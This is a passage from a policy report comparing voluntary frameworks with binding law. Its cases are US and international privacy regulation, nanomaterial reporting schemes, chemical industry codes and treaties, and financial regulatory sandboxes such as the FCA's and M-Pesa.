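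The FTC changed its position in May 2000 and voted three to two to ask Congress for a law. Its proposal closely resembled the model statute of 1998. Thomas Leary, who was in the minority, nevertheless wrote in the FTC's *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000) that a law on clearer disclosures would benefit both companies and customers.

In the FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000), the majority acknowledged with unusual directness that in 1998 the commission had recommended, "in light of industry efforts at that time", that Congress not legislate. But the majority softened the commission's earlier ultimatum, describing it only as a warning that more authority "might be necessary".

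For 22 months, from July 1998 to May 2000, the FTC told Congress to wait because companies were acting voluntarily, even though it had already drafted a statute. This is good evidence of displacement, which happened because officials chose to wait rather than because the public was content. In a survey the FTC cited in 2000, 82% of respondents from online households agreed that government should regulate how online companies use personal information.

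Supporters of voluntary frameworks could answer that the FTC used the time to learn. In December 1999 it appointed forty people to work out what "reasonable access" and "adequate security" should mean. They largely agreed on security but set out four competing definitions of access, ranging from access to everything a company holds about a person to access only to the data it uses in decisions such as granting credit. This work might have helped a future legislator draft a law, but the FTC's next chairman used it to argue against having one.

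### The reversal of 2001

Timothy Muris became FTC chairman in June 2001, under President George W. Bush. In *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, delivered on 4 October, Muris (2001) said it was too soon to conclude that anyone could write a workable general law. He pointed out that a 1999 statute had just made banks send customers privacy notices that hardly anyone could understand, and that the advisory committee had not agreed on how to apply the principles. He added that a law for the internet alone would treat the same information differently online and offline, that its costs were unknown, and that the internet's growth was slowing. He thought the FTC could do a great deal under existing laws, and planned to spend 50% more on privacy.

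Muris praised companies' progress but did not make it one of his main reasons for waiting. He also overstated that progress by saying that only 2% of sites had some form of privacy notice in 1998. That was the FTC's figure for comprehensive policies, and 14% had posted some notice.

In *Statement of Commissioner Sheila Anthony on the Commission's Privacy Agenda*, issued the same day, Anthony (2001) replied that Muris had not made the case for abandoning the request, and that the private sector as a whole was still failing to regulate itself. Other critics, quoted in Government Technology's *FTC Chiefs New Privacy Agenda Attacked*, said that Muris's approach would penalise only companies that had already adopted good practices. The FTC could act against a company that broke its published privacy policy, but it generally had no power to make a company publish one.

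Muris was willing to replace a voluntary scheme with a binding one when he could do it without Congress. In the same speech, he proposed a national do-not-call list because consumers had to rely on a voluntary list run by the industry or refuse each telemarketer separately. The FTC only had to amend its own telemarketing rule to create the list, which opened in 2003.

### Europe's laws and the pressure of trade

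No voluntary framework preceded the earliest European statutes. The German state of Hesse passed the first in 1970, as its government computerised its administration, and applied it only to public authorities. Sweden passed the first national law in 1973, after a census had alarmed people about what the state might do with computerised records. The Swedish law also covered companies, and it required anyone who wanted to keep a computerised register of people to get permission from a new Data Inspection Board. The HEW committee had read the Swedish inquiry's 1972 report and also wanted a law that covered companies. Experts in Sweden and the United States gave similar advice, but the legislatures acted on it differently.

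At the international level, Europe adopted a voluntary framework before binding rules. The Council of Europe issued non-binding principles for private data banks in September 1973 and for public ones a year later. Its binding treaty, Convention 108, opened for signature in January 1981 and took effect in October 1985. Countries that joined had to put its principles into domestic law. In return, other members could not block data transfers to them on privacy grounds alone, with some exceptions.

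This gave trading countries a reason to legislate. A British government committee had proposed principles for voluntary adoption in 1972, but Parliament did not pass a data protection law until 1984. By then, British businesses feared that countries with such laws would stop sending them data.

The European Commission also began with persuasion. In July 1981 it recommended that member states ratify Convention 108 by the end of 1982, and warned that it might otherwise propose legislation. Several members did not ratify. Italy had no general data protection law, so in 1989 the French data protection authority let Fiat's French company send employee records there only after the Italian parent promised in a contract to protect them. Disputes like this threatened the planned single market. The Commission proposed a directive in 1990, the EU adopted it in October 1995, and member states had three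 years to apply it. Their national laws still differed, which was a main reason the EU replaced the directive with a single law, the General Data Protection Regulation. The EU adopted the regulation in April 2016, and organisations have had to obey it since May 2018.

The 1995 Directive also restricted transfers of personal data to countries outside the EU that lacked adequate protection, which put pressure on the United States. In its 1997 framework, the White House noted the restriction and promised talks to make the EU's criteria flexible enough for the American approach. Under the resulting Safe Harbor arrangement of 2000, American companies could receive European data if they publicly promised to follow certain privacy principles, and the FTC could act against those that broke the promise. Trade pressure had helped to produce laws in Europe, but it led to another voluntary scheme in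 the United States because the American market was too important for Europe to cut off.

The EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and its successor in 2020. Both times officials negotiated a replacement, and Congress passed no general privacy law. This is weak evidence that the scheme had not been holding back a law, because the court objected mainly to surveillance by the US government, which a consumer privacy law would not have changed.

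### India's long wait

In October 2012 an expert group led by Ajit Prakash Shah, a retired judge, gave the Indian government nine privacy principles and recommended a statute to enforce them. India already had narrow rules on companies' use of sensitive data, but it did not pass a general law for more than a decade. The Supreme Court added pressure in August 2017 by ruling that privacy is a fundamental right. A government-appointed committee published a draft bill in 2018. The government introduced a revised version in 2019 and withdrew it in 2022, and Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023.

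Companies do not yet have to obey most of India's Digital Personal Data Protection (DPDP) Act. The government issued detailed rules in November 2025, but the main ones take effect on 13 May 2027, according to Sharma in *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock*. State Bank of India (SBI), the country's largest lender, aims to comply by December 2026, Business Standard reported in *SBI aims for DPDP compliance by December, ahead of May 2027 deadline* (2026).

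The authority meant to enforce the Act may be less prepared. *India's Data Protection Board* (Chaudhary, 2026) described the board in August 2026 as existing in law but not in practice. A rule that came into force on 13 November lets companies apply to the board to become consent managers, which handle people's permissions for the use of their data. *DPDP Dilemma* (Verma, 2026) questioned whether the board was ready for consent managers.

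Industry self-regulation does little to explain this delay. Much of the dispute over the drafts was about exemptions for the state and requirements to store data in India. India's outsourcing industry handled European data and wanted the EU to recognise Indian protections as adequate, but this trade pressure was not enough to produce a quick law.

### The lags compared

| Who must act | Framework | Binding law | Lag to enactment | Lag to application |
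|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | HEW principles, mid-1973 | Privacy Act, December 1974 | 18 months | 27 months |
| US websites that collect children's data | White House framework, July 1997 | Children's Act, October 1998 | 16 months | 34 months |
| US companies in general | HEW principles, mid-1973 | None by December 2026 | Over 53 years so far | Over 53 years so far |
| Countries that join Convention 108 | Council of Europe principles, September 1973 | Convention 108, January 1981 | 88 months | 144 months |
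| EU member states | Commission recommendation, July 1981 | Directive, October 1995 | 171 months | 207 months |
| Indian companies | Expert group's principles, October 2012 | 2023 Act | 130 months | 175 months, if the date holds |

The EU's figures overstate how long Europeans went without protection, because Germany, France and others had national laws throughout. Even so, binding rules were slow to follow frameworks in Europe and India too. In the United States, the HEW principles led to a law for federal agencies within 18 months, but half a century has passed without a general law for companies, so the framework alone cannot explain the American outcome.

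### Did self-regulation delay the American law?

The law on children's data gives some idea of what might have happened without the voluntary programmes. In the summer of 1998 the FTC asked Congress to pass a law on children's data but to wait on one for adults, and Congress did as it asked. If the FTC had asked for both laws, the same Congress might have passed them.

But children's privacy was an easier cause, and Congress did not simply follow the FTC's recommendations. The FTC asked for a privacy law for adults in May 2000, and the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing that month (*To Review the Federal Trade Commission's Survey of Privacy Policies*, 2000). More than 16 months then passed without a general law before Muris reversed the FTC's position. Of the 341 months between July 1998 and December 2026, the statements on record directly link only 22 months of waiting to self-regulation.

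Industry lobbying is hard to separate from self-regulation. The Online Privacy Alliance existed to promote voluntary programmes. It paid for one of the surveys that the FTC relied on in 1999, and its members testified in the Senate that year. Companies could offer its guidelines as an alternative to a law. Lobbying might have stopped a bill without the guidelines, but the commissioners gave the voluntary effort as their reason for waiting.

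The attacks of 11 September 2001 are a poor explanation for the FTC's reversal, although it came only three weeks later. Muris said he had developed his plan over the previous four months, so most of that work came before the attacks. CBS News (2001) also reported that he considered national security outside the FTC's reach. The attacks may have mattered more in Congress, where urgent security work left less time for consumer privacy.

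A dispute over *federal override*, in which a national law cancels state laws on the same subject, has blocked the most recent bills. Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, described three major proposals since 2022, all of which met disagreement over how strong the national standard should be and how many state laws it should cancel. A privacy lawyer told Quinlan that some failed because lawmakers from California and other states opposed cancelling their states' laws. In September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, managing director of the data-privacy non-profit IAPP, called the likelihood of a general law passing in 2026 "vanishingly small".

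The newest proposal is the SECURE Data Act, which House Republicans introduced in April 2026. At a June hearing, supporters presented it as an American alternative to Europe's rules, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026) reported that supporters also complained companies had to deal with privacy laws in 22 states, while critics said the bill would weaken the stronger state laws. States have kept legislating, and Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation*, counted four that enacted privacy laws in 2026.

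Companies' position has therefore changed since 1998, and self-regulation is no longer the obstacle to a federal law. Business groups that once offered voluntary programmes to avoid such a law now ask for one, because it would replace stricter or inconsistent state laws.

Whether individuals should be able to sue is another long-running dispute. In 1973, the HEW committee wanted them to have that right, and in October 2026, Suresh (2026) called for a Massachusetts bill to include it in an opinion piece for CommonWealth Beacon. Companies generally prefer to leave enforcement to officials. This dispute helps explain why recent federal bills failed, but it explains much less about the period from 1998 to 2000, when the FTC's own proposals relied on an agency to enforce the law.

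The dispute over whether federal law should override state law cannot explain the early years either. California passed the first general state privacy law in 2018, and before that a federal law would have had far fewer state protections to cancel. The later dispute may partly result from the earlier delay, since states acted after Congress had not. In that case, waiting for self-regulation had effects beyond the 22 months themselves, because Congress missed a period when a federal law had fewer opponents. But a federal law passed in 2000 might also have barred states from going further, which could have left Californians with weaker protection than they have now.

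## Chemicals: voluntary reporting, industry codes and treaties

The countries in the data protection cases differed in so many ways that the order of framework and law is only one possible reason for their different results. Rules on nanomaterials come closer to a controlled comparison. Within a seven-year period, Britain, the United States and France all asked companies for almost the same information about which nanomaterials they handled and what they knew about them. Reporting was voluntary in Britain and the United States but required by law in France.

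### Britain asks for volunteers

Nanomaterials are made of particles between about 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. Companies use them in sunscreens, paints, textiles and food because a substance can behave differently in very small pieces, for example by reacting more readily. These small pieces may also be harmful in ways that tests on larger pieces would miss. In the mid-2000s, governments did not know which nanomaterials were on their markets.

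Britain's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) ran a Voluntary Reporting Scheme from September 2006 to September 2008, asking companies and universities for data they already had. Defra (2009) explained that there was too little evidence to judge whether existing controls were adequate, and that the scheme would allow a better-informed debate about new ones. Chemistry World's *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme* reported that the minister responsible called wide participation critical and that the chairman of the industry's trade association welcomed the scheme. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, joined other academies in supporting it, provided it did not delay research into health and environmental risks.

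Hardly anyone took part in the UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme. Defra had received six submissions by April 2007 and believed that more were on the way (Bergeson, 2007). A year later it had nine. By then, Defra was helping to pay for a telephone survey to find out more about the companies it had hoped to hear from (Bergeson, 2008). It also wanted to explain the scheme's objectives and data requirements more clearly (Technology Law Source, 2008). By the seventh quarterly report, the total was eleven, with nine submissions from industry and two from academics (CSEP Library, 2009).

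### The American programme

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) already had some control over nanomaterials. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, companies must notify the agency before they make a new chemical. But the Act identifies a chemical by its molecular structure, regardless of particle size. Carbon nanotubes therefore counted as new, while nano-sized titanium dioxide was legally the same substance that paint makers had used for decades. Section 8(a) of the Act let the EPA close this gap without a new law, by ordering companies to report.

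The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a campaign group, says that one of the EPA's advisory committees called for reporting rules in 2005 (EDF, 2014). Denison, an EDF scientist, adds that a diverse group of stakeholders had urged the agency to limit the main part of any voluntary programme to six months and to prepare compulsory rules as a backstop. The EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) gives more weight to the committee's advice that a voluntary programme would be an important early step. The two accounts are compatible, but only EDF's explains what the EPA left out. The agency had no backstop rules in preparation when it launched the programme on 28 January 2008.

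Earlier, in 1998, the agency had asked companies to volunteer basic safety data on about 2,800 chemicals that they made or imported in large amounts, and warned that it would order tests on any that nobody sponsored. Companies sponsored more than 2,000 of them. In economic models of voluntary restraint, companies volunteer to avoid a law. The threat of mandatory tests gave them that reason in 1998, but the agency made no such threat in the nanomaterials programme.

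The programme had a basic part, in which companies sent existing information, and an in-depth part, in which they would help produce new test data. The EPA contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations and promoted the programme at over 30 meetings. By 8 December 2008, 29 companies and associations had reported on 123 materials, and four companies had agreed to join the in-depth part. About half of the materials came from one supplier, Strem Chemicals, whose entries include sugar-coated gold particles and other laboratory products.

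To find out what was missing, the EPA compared the submissions with two public databases of nanomaterials and products containing them. It estimated that companies had not reported about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale. That figure is probably too high, because the databases included foreign suppliers and products outside the Act, such as cosmetics. The agency also had to guess which materials some products contained. Still, very few submissions included toxicity studies, which were much of what the EPA needed.

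### What the voluntary years taught and cost

The EPA called its programme successful. It learned how to structure a reporting form and found several companies that should already have filed legal notices for their carbon nanotubes and fullerenes (cage-shaped carbon molecules). It also learned that "most companies are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials".

The EPA could have learned much sooner that most of the industry would not volunteer. After six months, it had heard from 16 companies and associations about 91 materials, and only one company had joined the in-depth programme. Britain received more than half of its eventual eleven submissions within seven months. With a six-month limit, regulators would still have learned most of what they did from either scheme.

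When few companies report voluntarily, a regulator can't tell whether there is little to report or companies are withholding information. Defra tried to find out with its telephone survey. Voluntary reporting of AI incidents has the same problem.

The delay from the voluntary approach is easier to estimate for the United States than for Britain. The advisory committee's working group gave its advice in November 2005, and the EPA said in January 2009 that it would consider compulsory reporting. The voluntary approach could explain the 38 months between those dates. The agency then took another 75 months to propose a rule, in April 2015, and 21 more to finish it, in January 2017.

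Only the first 38 months look like displacement. The EPA had the power to act and advice to use it, so selection (choosing a framework because no law could pass) is a poor explanation for its choice. The delay over the next 96 months had other causes. Arnold & Porter's *EPA Issues Final Rule Requiring Reporting on Nanoscale Substances* (2017) mentions a large number of public comments and scrutiny by the White House budget office. Denison and McCormick blamed opposition from industry and from other parts of the federal government "at every step". They had campaigned for the rule, so they are not neutral, but the budget office's scrutiny at least fits their account.

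The voluntary programme may also have helped to justify the rule. According to EDF, when the EPA described the planned rule in its autumn 2010 regulatory agenda, it cited gaps in the information it had received by January 2009. Without that evidence, opponents might have argued that companies would report voluntarily if asked.

Whether and how much the delay harmed health or the environment is unknown, partly because an investigation would have started with the missing reports. Denison and McCormick cite an OECD figure that the number of products containing nanomaterials rose fivefold worldwide between 2006 and 2011. The EPA continued to review nanomaterials that counted as new chemicals, so the gap was limited to new forms of existing substances.

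### The American rule gets few reports too

EPA's *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017) required companies to report what they knew, or could reasonably find out, about a nanomaterial's identity, production, uses, exposures and health effects. Companies had to report once for each distinct form and did not have to run new tests. The rule took effect on 14 August 2017, and companies had a year to report existing materials, according to the EPA's guidance.

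A legal duty to report did not solve the participation problem. In its 2020 *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)*, EPA forecast 285 respondents a year. The 2024 edition counted only 37 companies since 2017, not many more than the 29 companies and associations that had volunteered by the end of 2008. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2024), EPA cut its estimate of the yearly paperwork by 39,128 hours, to 961, mainly because it had received only 27 reports in three years.

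Exemptions explain at least part of this. The rule leaves out companies with annual sales below $11 million, small quantities made only for research, and nanomaterials that form part of a film on a surface. Companies also do not have to report a material if they have notified the EPA of it as a new chemical since 2005, and the agency had identified more than 275 such notifications by 2024. Some companies may have failed to comply. The EPA's figures do not show how much each explanation contributed, but the agency accounted for the exemptions in its forecast, which was still far too high.

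The rule's narrow duty probably owes more to the Act and to years of lobbying than to the voluntary programme. The Act directed the EPA to avoid duplicate reporting and keep costs low for small firms. The rule did excuse companies from repeating what they had already sent to the voluntary programme, but so few had taken part that this can't have mattered much.

### France starts with a law

In August 2009 the French parliament set a goal of making declarations of substances in nanoparticle form compulsory within two years. The duty entered French law on 12 July 2010, a decree in February 2012 defined its scope, and the register opened on 1 January 2013, according to *Éléments issus des déclarations des substances à l'état nanoparticulaire* (2026), an official report on the register. *France sets requirements for nanoparticles* (2013) reports that France was the first country in Europe with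 such a duty and that its ecology ministry called it a precaution.

France requires anyone who makes, imports or distributes at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial in a year to declare it annually. The first round brought in 3,409 declarations. The Food Packaging Forum reported that 2,776 remained after the authorities excluded materials that companies had declared by mistake. The second round produced 10,417 declarations from 1,490 French organisations, and the register still received 9,799 in 2025.

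Those totals are not directly comparable with the American ones. France counts each distributor in a supply chain, so one batch of titanium dioxide can appear in many declarations. Its register also covers products, such as cosmetics, that the American Act leaves out. The number of organisations is a fairer measure, and the gap is still very large. France had 1,490, despite its much smaller economy, compared with 29 volunteers in the United States.

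| | Britain | United States | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary scheme starts | September 2006 | January 2008 | None |
| Voluntary response | 11 submissions by the seventh quarterly report | 29 companies and associations by December 2008 | None |
| Binding duty applies | January 2020 | August 2017 | January 2013 |
| Months from September 2006 to that duty | 160 | 131 | 76 |
| Response to the binding duty | Not comparable | 37 companies from 2017 to the 2024 count | 1,490 French organisations in the second year |

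Britain's date comes from REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, which has required specific information on nanomaterials since January 2020. Britain was still in the EU for most of that month. REACH already covered nanomaterials, so British companies had some duties before then. The 2020 requirements are less extensive than the French ones. ANSES, the French health and safety agency that runs the register, points out in *Nanomaterials* that companies must register a substance under REACH only from one tonne a year.

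The French register has collected many declarations but little usable information. ANSES examined 52,000 of them from 2013 to 2017 and found that 90% of the data on the materials' physical characteristics, such as particle size and surface area, were unusable. Only 10% of the reports gave correct information about use. The agency blamed the flexibility that the government had allowed at the start to help companies, such as letting them enter "information unavailable". Customers also often import their supplier's declaration into their own, so errors spread down the supply chain. The ministry removed some of these options in January 2022.

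France can also order companies to hand over data on toxicity and exposure, but by January 2026, thirteen years after the register opened, the authorities had never done so. The register is still useful. Public health bodies have used it more than 28 times, for example to study construction workers' exposure to titanium dioxide. But even when companies have a binding duty to report, a regulator may not learn whether a material is dangerous.

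The comparison supports the suspicion that voluntary schemes delay binding duties, but France's timing weakens this evidence considerably. France legislated after the British and American results were public, so it could skip a step that others had already tried. If it had acted in 2006, it might have started with a voluntary scheme too.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984, a gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The next year, Canadian chemical producers launched a code of conduct called Responsible Care. The main American trade association adopted it in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow detailed codes on subjects such as pollution, transport and emergency planning. The industry, not the government, wrote and ran Responsible Care, but it provides rare evidence on how companies behave under a code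 that nobody enforces.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox published the best-known test, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, in 2000. They followed more than 3,000 American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, covering years before and after the code began. To see whether members were becoming cleaner relative to their peers, they weighted each plant's toxic emissions by how harmful the chemicals were and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of that size in that line of business.

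Companies that joined the code were already dirtier than non-members, and they improved more slowly afterwards. King and Lenox attributed this to the lack of explicit penalties. During the period they studied, members assessed their own compliance, so a company could benefit from the code's reputation without meeting its requirements.

Companies chose whether to join, so members may have had older plants that were harder to clean up, and might have done even worse without the code. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in a 2013 study of a longer period. They also found that members did worse, with toxicity-weighted pollution about 16% higher than at comparable plants outside the programme. In a companion study, however, they found that members had markedly fewer accidents. An explosion damages a company's own property and reputation, while routine emissions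 mostly harm other people, so a code without penalties may work better where companies already have a strong reason to be careful. The association later required outside audits, so the early results are a poor guide to the current code.

These researchers could measure the code's effect on pollution only because a law required facilities to report their emissions. Their data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register that Congress created in 1986 in response to Bhopal.

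Because that law came two years before American companies adopted Responsible Care, the code can't have delayed it. The code also didn't prevent Congress from ordering new rules on chemical accidents in 1990. The case that voluntary action displaced binding rules is stronger for security against terrorism. In October 2001 Senator Jon Corzine introduced a bill to make chemical plants assess and reduce their vulnerability to attack. The trade association added a compulsory security code for its members in June 2002, and a Senate committee approved the bill unanimously the next month. The industry then lobbied against the bill, which never reached a vote of the full Senate. Congress did not authorise binding security standards until October 2006.

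The code gave opponents of the bill an alternative to cite, but the industry had enough influence in Congress that it might have defeated the bill anyway. By 2005, the association was supporting a federal law, partly because its members were paying for security while many competitors outside it were not. Supporters of voluntary frameworks expect this incentive to lead companies to support legislation, though here it took about three years to appear.

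### Hazardous exports: from voluntary consent to a treaty

In the 1980s, companies in rich countries could export pesticides that their own governments had banned, often to countries without the staff to assess them. Campaigners and many importing countries wanted a rule of prior informed consent, under which an exporter could ship a listed chemical only if the importing government had agreed to accept it.

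The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted a voluntary code on pesticides in 1985. Drafts had included prior consent, but governments dropped it before the final vote. They accepted it in 1989, when the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) added a voluntary consent procedure to its guidelines on the chemical trade in May and the FAO added one to the pesticide code in November. The two organisations jointly sent importing governments a summary of the evidence on each listed chemical, collected their decisions and circulated these to exporting countries. Exporting governments had promised to make their companies respect the decisions, but had no legal duty to do so.

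The European Community wrote the procedure into its law in 1992. That year, governments at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro called for a binding international agreement by 2000. Negotiators began work in March 1996, finished in two years, and adopted the Rotterdam Convention on 10 September 1998. It came into force on 24 February 2004. The lag from the first voluntary procedure was therefore 112 months to enactment and 177 months to application.

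These long lags are weak evidence that the voluntary system delayed binding rules. Governments had rejected even voluntary consent in 1985, so they would hardly have accepted a binding version then. Negotiators also had a working procedure from the voluntary years, with national contact points and a list of chemicals. Much of the Convention turned this procedure into law, making it one of the clearest examples in any field of a voluntary system becoming binding. Countries kept using the voluntary system, adapted to the new treaty, while they waited for ratifications.

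The Convention weakened the system in one respect by making chemicals harder to list. Under the later voluntary procedure, a ban in one country could be enough to put a chemical forward for the list. Under the treaty, at least two countries in different regions must have banned or severely restricted it. All parties must then agree to the listing, and a few governments have used this rule since 2006 to keep out chrysotile asbestos, a proven cause of cancer. The listing rules seem to have become stricter because the list became binding, which gave governments more reason to block entries that create legal duties.

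### Why ozone was faster

The ozone treaties led to limits much faster. In the Vienna Convention of 22 March 1985, governments agreed to cooperate on research and exchange information about threats to the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The Convention was a binding treaty rather than a voluntary framework, but it set no limits on any chemical. The Montreal Protocol, adopted on 16 September 1987, set the first limits. It required countries to freeze their consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans) from July 1989, 51 months after the Vienna Convention, and then halve it by the end of the 1990s.

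The negotiations moved quickly partly because they had a target date. When the governments in Vienna failed to agree on limits, they passed a resolution asking UNEP to restart negotiations on a protocol and to convene a conference to adopt it, if possible in 1987. The target was weaker than a trigger, because nothing would have happened automatically if they had missed it. But it gave officials a timetable, which the EPA's nanomaterials programme never had for its rule.

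Pressure grew two months later, when British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Scientists had warned since 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, and the theory was well supported, but governments signed the Protocol before scientists had settled the cause of the Antarctic loss. The decisive measurements came out shortly afterwards.

The structure of the industry also helped. A few companies made nearly all CFCs, and the American firm DuPont produced about a quarter of the world's supply. DuPont said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. An American environmental group had sued the EPA, which agreed to a court-supervised timetable under which it would decide on domestic limits in 1987. American producers therefore faced possible rules that would not bind their European rivals, and in September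 1986 their lobby endorsed international limits.

These conditions all appeared together, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Climate change is a partial test of whether the deadline mattered. Governments adopted a climate convention in 1992 with no binding limits, and in 1995 gave themselves until 1997 to negotiate some. They met that deadline with the Kyoto Protocol. But substitutes for fossil fuels were expensive and emitters were widespread. The protocol did not come into force until 2005, and the United States never ratified it. This suggests that a deadline can help governments agree on a treaty on time, but that compliance depends more on cost and on who has to change.

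The Montreal Protocol also weakens the claim that only voluntary texts can keep up with new knowledge. Its members can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, without asking every parliament to ratify the change. In 1990, three years after adopting the protocol, they replaced the planned 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000.

### REACH: a slow law with no voluntary stage

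In the European Union, a major chemicals law took a long time even though the government intended to legislate from the start. Since 1981, companies had been required to test new chemicals before selling them in Europe, but the roughly 100,000 chemicals already on the market were exempt, and these made up almost all of the volume sold. Authorities could restrict an older chemical only after showing that it was a problem, and they had completed very few assessments.

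In February 2001 the European Commission published a White Paper, a formal plan for legislation, that proposed making companies supply safety data. The chemical industry had its own alternative, a worldwide voluntary programme begun in 1998 to assess about 1,000 chemicals sold in large volumes. Without waiting for the programme's results, the Commission proposed the REACH regulation (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) in October 2003, and the EU adopted it on 18 December 2006. Under REACH, a company may not make or import one tonne or more of a substance a year unless it registers the substance.

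Registration came in stages. Companies had to register the substances they sold in the largest amounts, and some of the most dangerous ones, by November 2010. They had until May 2018 to register those they sold in the smallest amounts. The White Paper had aimed to finish by 2012.

| From the White Paper of February 2001 to | Months |
|---|---|
| Adoption of REACH | 70 |
| First registration deadline | 117 |
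| Last registration deadline | 207 |

No voluntary framework caused these lags, so they are a useful baseline for the others. The EU took 70 months while trying to legislate, so a gap of that length between a voluntary code and a law is not enough to show displacement. REACH also became weaker during those years, which shows that a law can be weakened as well as delayed without a voluntary framework. The leaders of Britain, France and Germany wrote jointly to the Commission in 2003 to warn about the burden on industry, and the final law required much less testing of many substances made in small quantities than the early plans had.

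The revision of REACH has been even slower. In its chemicals strategy of October 2020, the Commission promised to propose a revision in 2022. The planned changes would have let regulators restrict the most harmful substances in consumer products as a group, without assessing each use separately. In 2022 the Commission postponed the proposal to the end of 2023, then left it out of its programme for 2024. After the 2024 European elections, a new Commission scheduled a narrower revision for the end of 2025. The Commission's internal review board rejected the supporting analysis that autumn, and the year ended without a proposal, 62 months after the strategy.

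The goal had changed in the meantime. Energy prices rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, chemical plants closed, and industry groups asked for relief from regulation. On 8 July 2025 the European Commission's *Proposition de règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2025) proposed simpler rules on chemical labelling, cosmetics and fertilisers, and described the chemical industry as one of the EU's most strategically important. The proposal does not revise REACH, but it reflects the priorities that had replaced those of the 2020 strategy.

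Companies had no voluntary code to offer in place of the revision, so displacement does not explain its postponement. In 2020 the Commission had set a date, as the governments in Vienna had in 1985. But only the Commission can propose an EU law, so it could move the date each time the politics changed.

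## Financial sandboxes: testing under supervision before rules are written

A chemical company could ignore Britain's voluntary reporting scheme and keep selling its nanomaterials, but a financial start-up usually can't take a customer's money without a licence, which comes with many rules. A sandbox lets the start-up test its product on real customers with some of those rules relaxed.

Sandboxes therefore raise a different question from voluntary principles, which is whether permanent rules for the new product will come late. A company that signs a set of principles may have had no binding duties on the subject before, but a sandbox firm starts with binding duties, keeps most of them, and can lose its permission if it breaks the terms of the test.

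### How the British scheme works

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms treat customers and markets, opened its sandbox in June 2016. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) lists five entry tests. A firm must carry out or support financial business in the UK, have a genuinely new idea, offer consumers an identifiable benefit, need the sandbox, and be ready to start. Under the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria*, a business model that already fits the rules counts against an applicant, as does having its own supervisor to ask.

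Each successful applicant gets a case officer and whichever of four tools it needs. The most common is a restricted authorisation, a licence that covers only the activities and volumes in the test plan. The FCA can also explain how a rule applies to the firm, promise in a letter not to take enforcement action over the test, or waive one of its own rules, though it can't waive an act of Parliament.

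The FCA limits the number of customers in each test and adds safeguards to suit the product. One firm promised to sell a customer's home within 90 days or lend the customer 95% of its value interest-free, so the FCA required the firm to hold extra capital. Every firm also needs a plan for ending the test early without harming customers, and one firm used its plan because too few customers signed up.

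Tests normally last about six months. The firm then has three months to send in a final report, and must apply to have the restrictions on its licence lifted, according to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*. Of 146 firms that applied to the first two rounds, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 went on to test. Some found the rules were still too strict. Start-ups that wanted to be insurers often couldn't meet the initial requirements, but could sell policies backed by an established insurer instead.

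### M-Pesa: a letter, then a law

Kenya allowed a much larger experiment nine years earlier with M-Pesa, a service from the mobile operator Safaricom that lets people send money with a basic phone. Kenya had no clear rules for such a service. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026) recounts that the central bank issued a letter of no objection in February 2007, a formal statement that a plan does not violate existing law.

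*Kenya's new regulatory framework for e-money issuers*, published by GSMA, the trade body for mobile operators, explains that until 2014 these letters also contained the providers' financial and conduct requirements. Safaricom therefore had duties from the start, but they came from a regulator's letter to one company rather than a law covering the whole market.

Kenya enacted its National Payment System Act on 2 December 2011, 58 months after the letter. The Act came into force on 24 March 2014, according to Kenya Law's *National Payment System Act* (2011). The Treasury issued detailed regulations in August 2014, 90 months after the letter. By then Kenya had 26.2 million registered mobile money accounts, and 59% of adults actively used the service.

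The letter can't easily explain all 90 months, because for 27 of them the Act had already passed and was waiting to come into force. Officials had also kept drafting rules, which is a sign of conversion more than of displacement. The Central Bank of Kenya's *Retail Transfers Regulation, 2011* (2011), for example, would have set minimum consumer protection standards for payments by banks and other companies.

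The first 58 months are harder to judge. If the central bank had refused to let M-Pesa start without legislation, Kenya would have had no mobile money service and little reason to hurry to pass a law. *Trends in Telecommunication Reform 2016*, a report by the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), describes the early restraint as a way to encourage innovation, with formal oversight added over time. But a working service and a regulator that could set conditions by letter probably also made a law less urgent. Each new user made M-Pesa more useful to others, which helped one company build a very strong position before the permanent rules arrived.

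### Crypto-assets: eleven years from first tests to full rules

Crypto firms were among the first to use the British sandbox. In its first two rounds, 17 firms used distributed ledgers, the shared databases on which crypto-assets run. One firm converted pounds into a digital currency and then into South African rand, and completed every transfer within an hour. Because a digital currency can lose value or disappear during a transfer, the FCA often made such firms promise to refund any lost money in full.

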